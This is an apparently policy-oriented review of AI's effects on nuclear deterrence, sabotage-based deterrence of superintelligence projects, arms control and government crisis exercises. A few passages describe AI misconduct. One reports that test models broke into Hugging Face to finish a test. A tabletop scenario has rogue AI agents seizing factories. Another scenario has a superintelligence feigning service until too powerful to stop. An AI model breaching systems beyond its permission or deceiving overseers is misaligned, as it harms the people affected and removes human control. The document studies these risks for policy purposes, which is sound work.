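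The size of C is disputed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first country to control an AGI would dominate the other in every domain, leaving it no credible second strike. Fearon denies this. North Korea has a tiny economy but is still nearly impossible to invade, because it could destroy cities in return. If the other country can still retaliate after AGI, the leader is limited in what it can demand, and C stays well below the cost of a nuclear war.

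### Whether retaliation would survive

An attacker has to destroy nearly every weapon at once. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has an independent 98% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8%, and on average four warheads survive. To have even a 50% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.65% per warhead.

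Warheads are rarely independent of one another, which weakens this argument. If the same 200 warheads are on ten submarines, and the attacker sinks each submarine with probability 0.98, the chance of destroying everything rises to about 82%, because the attacker has to succeed only ten times. Similarly, Kent and colleagues found in 1988 that the types of weapon and the way countries based them affected stability more than the total number did, and that merely cutting the numbers could reduce stability.

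Command links are the most serious shared weakness. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a cyberattack cuts the whole force's command links for as long as the attacker needs. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation is then 0.30 plus 0.70 × 0.018, or about 31%, even though each warhead is as hard to destroy as before. Adding warheads would hardly help, since they would all depend on the same links.

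Nuclear powers have prepared for this failure. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon to destroy. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, which they are to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that could pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker if contact with the leadership was lost. Fearon adds that damage to communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before communications returned. These backups make a total failure much less likely, but some do so by loosening central control over the weapons.

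Sceptics also doubt that better intelligence could ever make an attacker certain. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), as summarised by Fearon, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning that no feasible computer could do it, because the attacker lacks information and the defender can keep adding decoys. AI could also help with the deception. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that use deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to create illusions for an enemy. Winter-Levy shares Geist's general conclusion but is not sure he would call the problem intractable.

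Fearon's own argument depends less on the limits of computers. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence would make the result predictable. A disarming strike also involves thousands of steps that nobody can test together, so even a superintelligent system would have little basis for calculating the strike's chance of success. Lalwani doubts that a president who was told the location of every Chinese weapon "with 100% certainty" would believe it.

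But a country might strike without being certain of destroying the whole arsenal. The 2% figure is the chance of a perfect strike, whereas A measures the damage the attacker expects from retaliation, and four surviving warheads would do less damage than 200. Many academics regard the difference as unimportant, since losing a few cities would already be a catastrophe that no political aim could justify. American policy has long followed another view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI helped to destroy 98% of an arsenal, A would barely change on the academics' view but might fall by more than half on the damage limitation view. Better sensors cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how much loss a country would accept.

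Stability also depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast the threatened country adapts (Winter-Levy). If the advantage comes faster, a first strike is unusually tempting until the threatened country adapts. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Defenders can be very slow to adapt. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century.

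Other defences, such as netting and dummy trucks, take much less time than building a new submarine. The attacker also faces delays, because its armed forces must test a new capability and train people to use it before staking the country on it. Rivals would notice some preparations, such as filling the oceans with sensors or building thousands of interceptors. They might not notice better software for analysing existing satellite images, so the most important windows of vulnerability may be ones the threatened country doesn't know about.

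Protecting retaliatory forces creates other risks. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A submarine that communicates less is harder to find but also harder to control, and a local commander with authority to launch might do so by mistake. More decoys and warheads would also alarm the other side. A country could therefore keep its ability to retaliate, and with it strategic stability in the narrow sense, while arms-race stability collapsed and accidents became more likely. Geist himself thinks AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable.

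AI could also make a first strike less attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the case for using it in early warning. With fewer false alarms, leaders would overestimate q less often. If fewer attacks went undetected, the defender would have a better chance to respond before its missiles were hit, so an attacker would face a higher A. Earlier detection would also give leaders more time to think. These gains depend on warning software that is accurate and that people do not trust too much, which is hard to ensure because there are no real nuclear attacks to train it on. Horowitz expects countries confident of their ability to retaliate to be more careful about where they use AI. Countries that feel vulnerable would be more likely to take risks with it, and their mistakes would be the most dangerous.

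### Whether the old concept still works

The evidence supports keeping the concept of strategic stability. Every technical route described here changes A or q, and Kent and his colleagues' reasoning about Soviet missiles applies equally well to software that searches for mobile launchers. The concept also helps officials distinguish between AI projects that look alike. Software that helps a country hide its own submarines makes it safer without threatening any other country's ability to retaliate, whereas software that finds the enemy's submarines may make both countries less safe.

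Preventive war is a partial exception. Cold War stability theory dealt mainly with the fear of an imminent attack, but a government might instead attack because it expects to fall behind in AI. Adding C to the formula accounts for this motive, but C depends on what AGI would let its owner do, and nuclear strategy offers no way to measure that.

The facts needed to judge stability have also become harder to check. A government can count a rival's launchers, but it cannot inspect the rival's image-analysis software or unused cyber exploits. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on what stability means and still disagree about whether they have it. Given this uncertainty, Lalwani suggests that governments bring AI experts into nuclear policy, search command systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and discourage officials from boasting about a coming wonder weapon, since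 a rival may be unable to tell that the boast is false.

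## Deterring rivals from building superintelligence

A country that fears falling under a rival's domination may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. James Fearon explained why in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fight anyway is that neither can rely on the other to keep its promises.

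Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10, so fighting is worth 40 to either side. Now suppose that one of them will soon have a 90% chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth nothing to the other (10 minus 10), and the stronger country will be able to take almost everything. To avoid a war today, the rising country would promise its rival 45 and keep 55. But nothing would make it honour the promise once it was strong, so the declining country does better to fight now for 40. Both countries end up worse off than under the deal, even though neither has miscalculated.

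AI could make a country's promises of restraint especially hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today might be trivial to it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions might also change under new leaders or greater temptation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a rival would start a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

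### How mutual sabotage would work

The most developed proposal for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced in March 2025. Under MAIM, if one country makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed.

Each country first spies on its rivals to find out how far they have got. When a project looks threatening, a rival covertly sabotages it, for instance by degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If that is not enough, the rival launches open cyberattacks on data centres, and as a last resort it destroys data centres or their power supplies. Governments that expect this response should decide that a bid for dominance is not worth attempting. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds two other possible attacks, assassinating AI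 researchers and wrecking electronics across the United States with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the country.

Although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, MAIM threatens to act first rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing how governments would behave, not urging anyone to attack. They think governments would be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone had a theory about it. To make this less dangerous, they recommend that governments discuss which activities would provoke them, agree on ways to inspect data centres, and put those data centres far from cities. Delaney separates the forecast that countries will behave this way from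 the judgement that they should. Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of the proposal does not always keep the two separate. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival country were engineering the next generation of AI on their own.

### When sabotage is worth the risk

Suppose a government expects to lose 40 units, on average, if a rival's project continues. This allows for the chance that the project fails or that the rival never abuses its power. Let s be the probability that sabotage stops the project, and let E be the average cost of the escalation that might follow. If failed sabotage leaves the original danger unchanged, sabotage is worthwhile when

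s × 40 > E.

Suppose a successful cyberattack would avert a loss of 40, but attacking would also cause 20 in harm from escalation. With an 80% chance of success, the attack averts an expected loss of 32, so the government gains 12 by attacking. If the rival improves its security and the chance of success falls to 40%, the attack averts an expected loss of only 16, and the government would lose 4. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. The rival can do the same calculation, so better security also makes the threat of a cyberattack less believable.

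Better security may not prevent an attack, because the government may have other weapons. Suppose a missile strike has a 90% chance of success and an escalation cost of 30. It averts an expected loss of 36, for a net gain of 6. The cyberattack was the better choice before the security improvements, but afterwards the missile strike is the only option that beats doing nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify this problem in MAIM. They argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. Against a nuclear power, E for a missile strike might well be 60, and then the government would do nothing.

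The loss that sabotage averts also depends on what counts as success. Delaying a project by six months may avert very little unless the threatened country can use the time to catch up or negotiate.

### What has to be true

For MAIM to work, countries must be able to see what their rivals are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but a better algorithm, which is harder to detect, may matter just as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built far more cheaply than its American competitors had built theirs. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a superintelligence project that does not exist, or it might miss a real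 one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections could improve visibility. They are right about the race, but bad information does more harm when governments have a policy of attacking projects that look dangerous.

Governments must also recognise when a project has become dangerous. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he did earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, when AI research becomes fully autonomous and AI systems design their successors. They add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could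 bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold. But AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues note, so full autonomy may arrive gradually. Delaney warns that a country could expand its computing power and training runs in steps too small to provoke anyone.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the opposite worry, that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, the recursion would take months to years.

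For deterrence to hold, the sabotage also has to work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think far less would be enough. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful country could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time that a country in a race can't easily spare. This is a good argument that sabotage could delay a project today, but a weaker one for lasting deterrence, because a country that expected sabotage would have good reason to start on the fixes early.

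Even if everyone believes the threat, it may not deter. A country that defies MAIM loses only its AI project, which it would have had to give up anyway, whereas a country that starts a nuclear war can lose its cities, which is far worse than holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr therefore expect some countries to take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a country would continue whatever the consequences, but say that MAIM would be useful even then, because the country would have to spend heavily on protection and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. Those effects would be worth having, but they would slow a race rather than prevent it.

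Finally, retaliation has to stay limited. The three RAND critics fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack on them could look like the start of a larger war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that gradual escalation gives both sides time to negotiate, since the target learns from early, mild sabotage that it has crossed a line. Elsewhere they say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can prove who did it. These two defences conflict, because if a training run fails and nobody knows why, the target does not learn which line it crossed or whose it was. It might not suspect sabotage at all, or it might retaliate against the wrong country.

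Delaney has made rough guesses at the probabilities behind this forecast, taking China as the threatened country. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. On the same figures, there is about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to end in a major war.

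### Which dangers it addresses

Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd list five hard national security problems that AGI might create. MAIM does much better on some of them than on others:

- **Sudden "wonder weapons" that give one country a decisive advantage.** This is the danger MAIM is designed for. If it works, nobody gets far enough ahead to build them.
- **A broader shift in the balance of power.** MAIM might stop a sudden bid for dominance. It would do little about a country that used ordinary AI to grow faster than its rivals for many years, since no single step would justify an attack.
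- **Weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts.** A terrorist using a stolen or open-weight model has no large data centre to threaten. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cover this danger with a separate policy of keeping advanced chips and models from spreading. MAIM could even make it worse, because security weak enough to let in a rival's spies may also let in thieves.
- **AI systems that act on their own and threaten global security.** MAIM could help by discouraging fully automated research, in which people would have least control over the result. But destroying a data centre does nothing about a copy that has already left it, and a saboteur who poisons a model may make it less predictable.
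- **Strategic instability.** The critics think MAIM would make this worse, while its defenders think an unregulated race would be worse still.

So the value of MAIM depends on which of these dangers is most likely. In a 2025 collection of papers by Kreps and colleagues, published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon argues that the first two are too unlikely to justify pre-emptive attacks. He worries more about weapons of mass destruction spreading to terrorists and, to a lesser extent, about instability. If he is right, MAIM is most effective against the dangers that least require it. Mueller warns, however, that fear of a weapon could start a war even if the weapon is impossible to build.

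### Arms control for AGI

An agreement would be less dangerous than a standing threat of sabotage, if countries could check that their rivals were keeping to it. A voluntary pause would probably fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region" in its model, where countries race to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by it, because letting the other go first would be worse. A promise to pause doesn't change those payoffs. Hendrycks and Khoja also think wary rivals would reject an unenforceable halt, and they present MAIM as a way to reach an enforceable one.

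Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the 2025 collection, think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI. Civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make the difference visible, for example by requiring military systems to use distinct hardware or carry watermarks. Companies would have reason to join, since members could win government contracts and outsiders might lose access to valuable markets. The cartel could make military AI easier to monitor, but a superintelligence project might look entirely civilian, since a company automating its own research would not need to build anything the cartel classed as military.

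Miles Brundage proposes limits on the most capable systems, whoever owns them. Countries would agree on basic standards for safety and security and verify compliance partly by tracking computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so a country that can account for how it used most of its chips has little "dark compute" left for a secret project. Violators could lose access to new chips and, in extreme cases, face military threats from the other members. Brundage distinguishes these threats from a pre-emptive strike because the violator would have broken a standard that everyone knew in advance. That would solve MAIM's problem of unclear thresholds, but a military threat against a nuclear power would be no more credible.

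The National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia regards AI as a general-purpose capability and thinks it is a mistake to treat it as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and limit. It sees countries as competing over AI's industrial inputs, and suspects that China would gain from slowing everyone else while it caught up. Brundage's plan partly answers this criticism, since chips are an industrial input. But he acknowledges that outside observation is unlikely to show what the chips are used for, and the tools that might reveal it need much more research.

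### Resilience and restraint

Several 2026 alternatives to MAIM would make an attack less tempting instead of threatening one. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, stay roughly level in AI, and protect their societies and data centres well enough to withstand an attack. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

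Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country ever gains a sudden, comprehensive advantage. If fully automated research instead produced a rapid leap, even a resilient country might fall too far behind to recover. Either could happen, so this assumption is a weak point in his plan, as the assumption of a sudden leap is in MAIM.

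Patell and Guest look for ways to make a promise of restraint believable despite the problem Fearon identified. The United States could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or make some uses of AI against other countries technically impossible. They admit that this would probably not reassure a rival who was certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and abuse it. But a rival may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. If each of these had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight, and a modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

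These strategies disagree about how well governments should protect their AI companies, which governments can decide now. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, whereas Mazarr wants to harden, hide and disperse them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is closer to Mazarr. It recommends that the United States threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against any country that steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure, and calls the lack of such a policy a significant gap. The case for protection is strong because criminals and terrorists may try to steal models however superintelligence arrives. But if a country protected its projects while racing ahead in secret, its rivals would have the same reason to attack as the declining country in Fearon's example, and fewer ways to do so without missiles.

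## Recognising an AI crisis and finding its cause

Deterrence and restraint depend on governments understanding what has happened to them. If a training run fails or a port stops working, officials have to decide whether it is an emergency and who or what caused it, often before they have much evidence.

A crisis is a serious threat that decision-makers have little time to deal with and do not fully understand. An accident, meaning an unintended event that does harm, need not be a crisis. If a warehouse robot kills a worker because a sensor failed, the danger ends when somebody switches the robot off, and investigators can take months to find the fault. Slow harm can also be serious without being a crisis, because there is no particular day on which a government has to act. For example, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes how people might automate skilled work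 so thoroughly that nobody remembers how to do it by hand.

The boundaries between accidents, slow harms and crises are blurred. A laboratory accident can start a pandemic, and slow harm can turn into a crisis without any dramatic event. If AI-assisted attacks on hospitals grew by 10% a week, each week would look much like the one before, but after six months there would be about 12 times as many attacks.

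Officials have to judge whether they are in a crisis because the answer determines who is in charge. Police and technical agencies handle ordinary cyberattacks, whereas a national crisis goes to ministers, who can use emergency powers and call other governments. Officials also need to establish who or what caused the incident (attribution), because a response that suits one culprit may be disastrous for another. In one set of table-top exercises, where participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis, the emergency was obvious but the culprit was unknown. Players in another set knew roughly who was responsible but could not agree whether they were in a crisis.

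### An attack with no known culprit

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises on AI crises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario most relevant to attribution.

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The format is designed for 10 to 16 people, and these groups had 11 to 14. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. The organisers set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that politics and technical weaknesses would be much the same as in 2025.

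In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted life across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. The government now knows that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through the world's computer networks and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

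The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war. The United States should respond assertively and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** The United States should build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **Uncontrolled AI agents.** The United States should quickly work with China to lock down networks before the agents spread any further.

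A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

An example with invented numbers shows how long officials should wait to find out who is responsible. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that it is China and a 40% chance that it is AI agents. Confronting China averts 100 units of harm if China is responsible, but does 150 if AI agents are, because it risks a needless war. Cooperating with China averts 100 units if AI agents are responsible, but does 50 if China is, because it helps the attacker. On average, confronting China then has no net benefit (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150), while cooperating averts a net 10 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50), even though China is more likely to be responsible. If officials knew who was responsible, they could choose the right response and avert 100 units, a gain of 90.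 If each day of delay does 20 units of harm, they should be willing to wait four days to find out, but not the week it took in the story. If they could halve the daily harm, even a week's wait would be worthwhile.

In the meantime, the players looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, which would limit the damage and make sense whoever was behind the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The term somewhat understates the risk, because if the United States suddenly secured its military communications, China might think it was preparing for war. Fear of further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive measures when they knew least about who was responsible.

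Every group wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Foreign companies had probably made many of the robots, so American officials would need those companies' help too.

In the second turn, the players learned what had attacked them but were still unsure what to do. They wanted to know who had made the agents, whether their release was deliberate, and what they were trying to achieve. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In both groups that discussed how to guide the public, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be infected. Some players asked for rules of engagement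 for an enemy that was neither a state nor a person.

In the first turn, the players mainly lacked information, since knowing the culprit would have settled which of the three responses to choose. Their remaining confusion in the second turn suggests that they also lacked concepts and capacity. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, and that most of the useful work had to happen beforehand.

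### A crisis without a threshold

The European exercises posed the opposite problem. RAND Europe ran them with the British AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet members. In the scenario Shamir and colleagues describe, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model. Without an agreed threshold, the officials lost time arguing about whether the pace and scale of the attacks amounted to a national crisis.

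The scenario made it awkward for the government to admit there was a crisis. It had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure and harming a strategic asset. Officials depended on the developer's account of the model's risks and had an incentive to believe it, even though the developer had an incentive to play the risks down. The national agencies also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

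In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop the criminals. The first turn was therefore the best time to act, but the officials had used part of it deciding whether to treat the attacks as a crisis.

A threshold is a type of decision procedure and needs to be just as specific. For example, a government might require its cyber agency to call ministers together within six hours if AI-assisted attacks shut down emergency care at five hospitals in three days. The agency could still call a meeting for other reasons, since a fixed test can miss new types of emergency. Counting hospitals would not detect a stolen AI model, for example. False alarms are less of a problem if crossing the threshold only requires ministers to meet and lets them decide the response, because a needless meeting is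 far less disruptive than a needless shutdown.

The officials found that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They were less sure how widely to share intelligence abroad, with options ranging from a small group of trusted allies to potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, which is a reason to set up the necessary channels before a crisis begins.

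### Other kinds of uncertainty

Officials sometimes have to decide whether there is a crisis before anyone has been hurt. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. The players first had to judge whether either claim was technically believable. How much time they thought they had then depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

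*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis that begins when somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to design. The virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Across ten exercises, 119 participants debated whether AI merely made existing biological threats worse or changed them fundamentally, and whether it was better to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. These measures do not depend on attribution, because surveillance can detect an outbreak whether it came from an enemy, a laboratory or an animal.

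Even when the attacker is known, its intentions may be unclear. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of Congress defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, with an AI agent playing Beijing. In the first round, the agent focused its cyberattacks on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. CSIS's *Red Kraken* argues that such a delay would be valuable to China partly because American leaders would have to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. An attacker may also have no hostile purpose. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, an online AI community, to complete their test.

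A crisis can also be well under way before anyone notices it. In *Intelligence Rising*, a longer game, teams play governments and technology companies competing to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each turn, teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort, and they can keep these choices secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players often stole each other's AI models or research secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end of the game. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments were usually slow and reactive, and were still dealing with the effects of one generation of AI when the next arrived.

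Participants in a Canadian workshop suggested looking for warning signs earlier. In March 2025 about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day to consider five possible futures for 2030, ranging from a halt in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, they recommended international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete measures and agreed triggers for a response. They also recommended an incident reporting system modelled on aviation safety, and protection for whistleblowers. The case for capability triggers is strongest in the last of the five futures, where the superintelligence pretends to serve people until it is too powerful to stop. If governments waited for visible damage in that future, they would respond too late. Capability triggers would let them respond sooner, but would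 also flag some models that never do harm, so governments would have to accept more false alarms.

Although the exercises covered very different events, players repeatedly found that they could not tell what an AI system could do, or had done, without relying on the companies that built such systems. Both the American and the European players wanted their own technical expertise, ways to get information from companies quickly, and working channels to foreign governments in place before a crisis began. RAND designed most of the exercises and the European ones used its format, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But *Intelligence Rising* and the Canadian workshop, which had different organisers and methods, reached similar conclusions about information.

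### How much the exercises prove

Organisers design scenarios to be difficult, and this can produce the findings they report. The players in *Robot Insurgency* concluded that attribution was vital, but the exercise withheld the culprit's identity for the whole first turn. The players also wanted incompatible responses for different culprits, which is more informative, although the organisers had supplied some of the options they discussed. Similarly, governments in *Intelligence Rising* could take only two policy actions per turn. Companies had the same limit, but it would make even an energetic government look slow.

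Many players in Robot Insurgency may also have been unaware of the government's plans. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. In another session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. An outside analyst could think the government has no plan for shutting down dangerous robots when it does have one. The European evidence is stronger on this point because the players were senior officials, who were much more likely to know whether their country had a threshold for declaring an AI crisis.

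The players of *Intelligence Rising* were mainly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and at least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge of AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that players acting as China's government usually prioritised safety. But most of these players were not Chinese, so their choices are evidence of what Western enthusiasts expect from China and only weak evidence of what China would do.

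None of these exercises had a control group. To find out whether better attribution improves decisions, organisers would have to give it to some groups and withhold it from otherwise similar ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might be able to trace the attack rapidly, which would be a step towards such a test. Four runs are also too few to establish a firm pattern. If a typical group would reach a certain conclusion only half the time, all four groups would still reach it in one of every 16 such series, and the organisers might mistake chance for a pattern. The three facilitators who wrote up the lessons of *Intelligence Rising* had also helped to design the game and had run it. They relied partly on memory because they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

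Finally, participants in a table-top exercise only talk, so they do not face public anger, exhaustion or the risk that a mistake will kill someone. They may discover that nobody has a list of data centres to call, but if there is a list, they will not discover that half the telephone numbers on it are wrong. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber security, argues that checklists and response plans are not enough, and that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find their operational blind spots.

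Discussing a hypothetical crisis can lead to action if the means to act are already in place. After the US Army discussed a hypothetical conflict with 14 technology executives, it planned to buy some AI tools the exercise had suggested and have two cyber defence units test them, Breaking Defense reports. It could move quickly because it had already set aside money for rapid purchases. Outsiders often find it harder to learn whether an exercise changed anything. More than 50 experts from governments and companies took part in the first joint AI exercise between the US government and industry, in June 2024, but the organisers did not reveal what incident they had simulated, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Such secrecy is normal and may be sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the participants later fixed what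 went wrong.

These exercises are still some evidence against the view that institutions learn only from disasters. EUISS's *An insight into crisis scenarios, simulations and exercises* points out that governments have often started crisis exercises after a shock such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the European Union stepped up its own after Russia seized Crimea. The AI exercises began before any comparable AI disaster. They are most useful for finding what a government lacks, since a single session with the right officials can reveal that nobody has agreed a threshold. Organisers could test whether having a threshold would make officials act sooner by giving one to half the groups and comparing response times. Twenty sessions of two hours each would take 40 hours, less than half the time that RAND's series had already used by October 2025.

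## AI models as advisers in a military crisis

Players in these exercises repeatedly lacked expertise and time. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce an expert-sounding answer in seconds, and armed forces already use them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that described Anthropic's model Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran.

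A model can shape a decision even when a person makes it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) foresee models helping senior officials by summarising documents, predicting an adversary's moves and recommending actions. A summary can mislead by leaving something out. If a model condenses 500 intelligence reports into one page and omits the one that explains the enemy's troop movements as a routine exercise, the president won't know to ask about it.

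A forecast affects the decision more directly. In the earlier first-strike example, striking looked better once a country's leaders put the chance of an enemy attack above 45%. An adviser who raises the leaders' estimate from 40% to 50% makes striking look better without recommending it. Recommendations matter too, because leaders under pressure are likely to choose from the options they are given. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes software that would draft lists of options for military planners.

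### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how models handle a nuclear crisis. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

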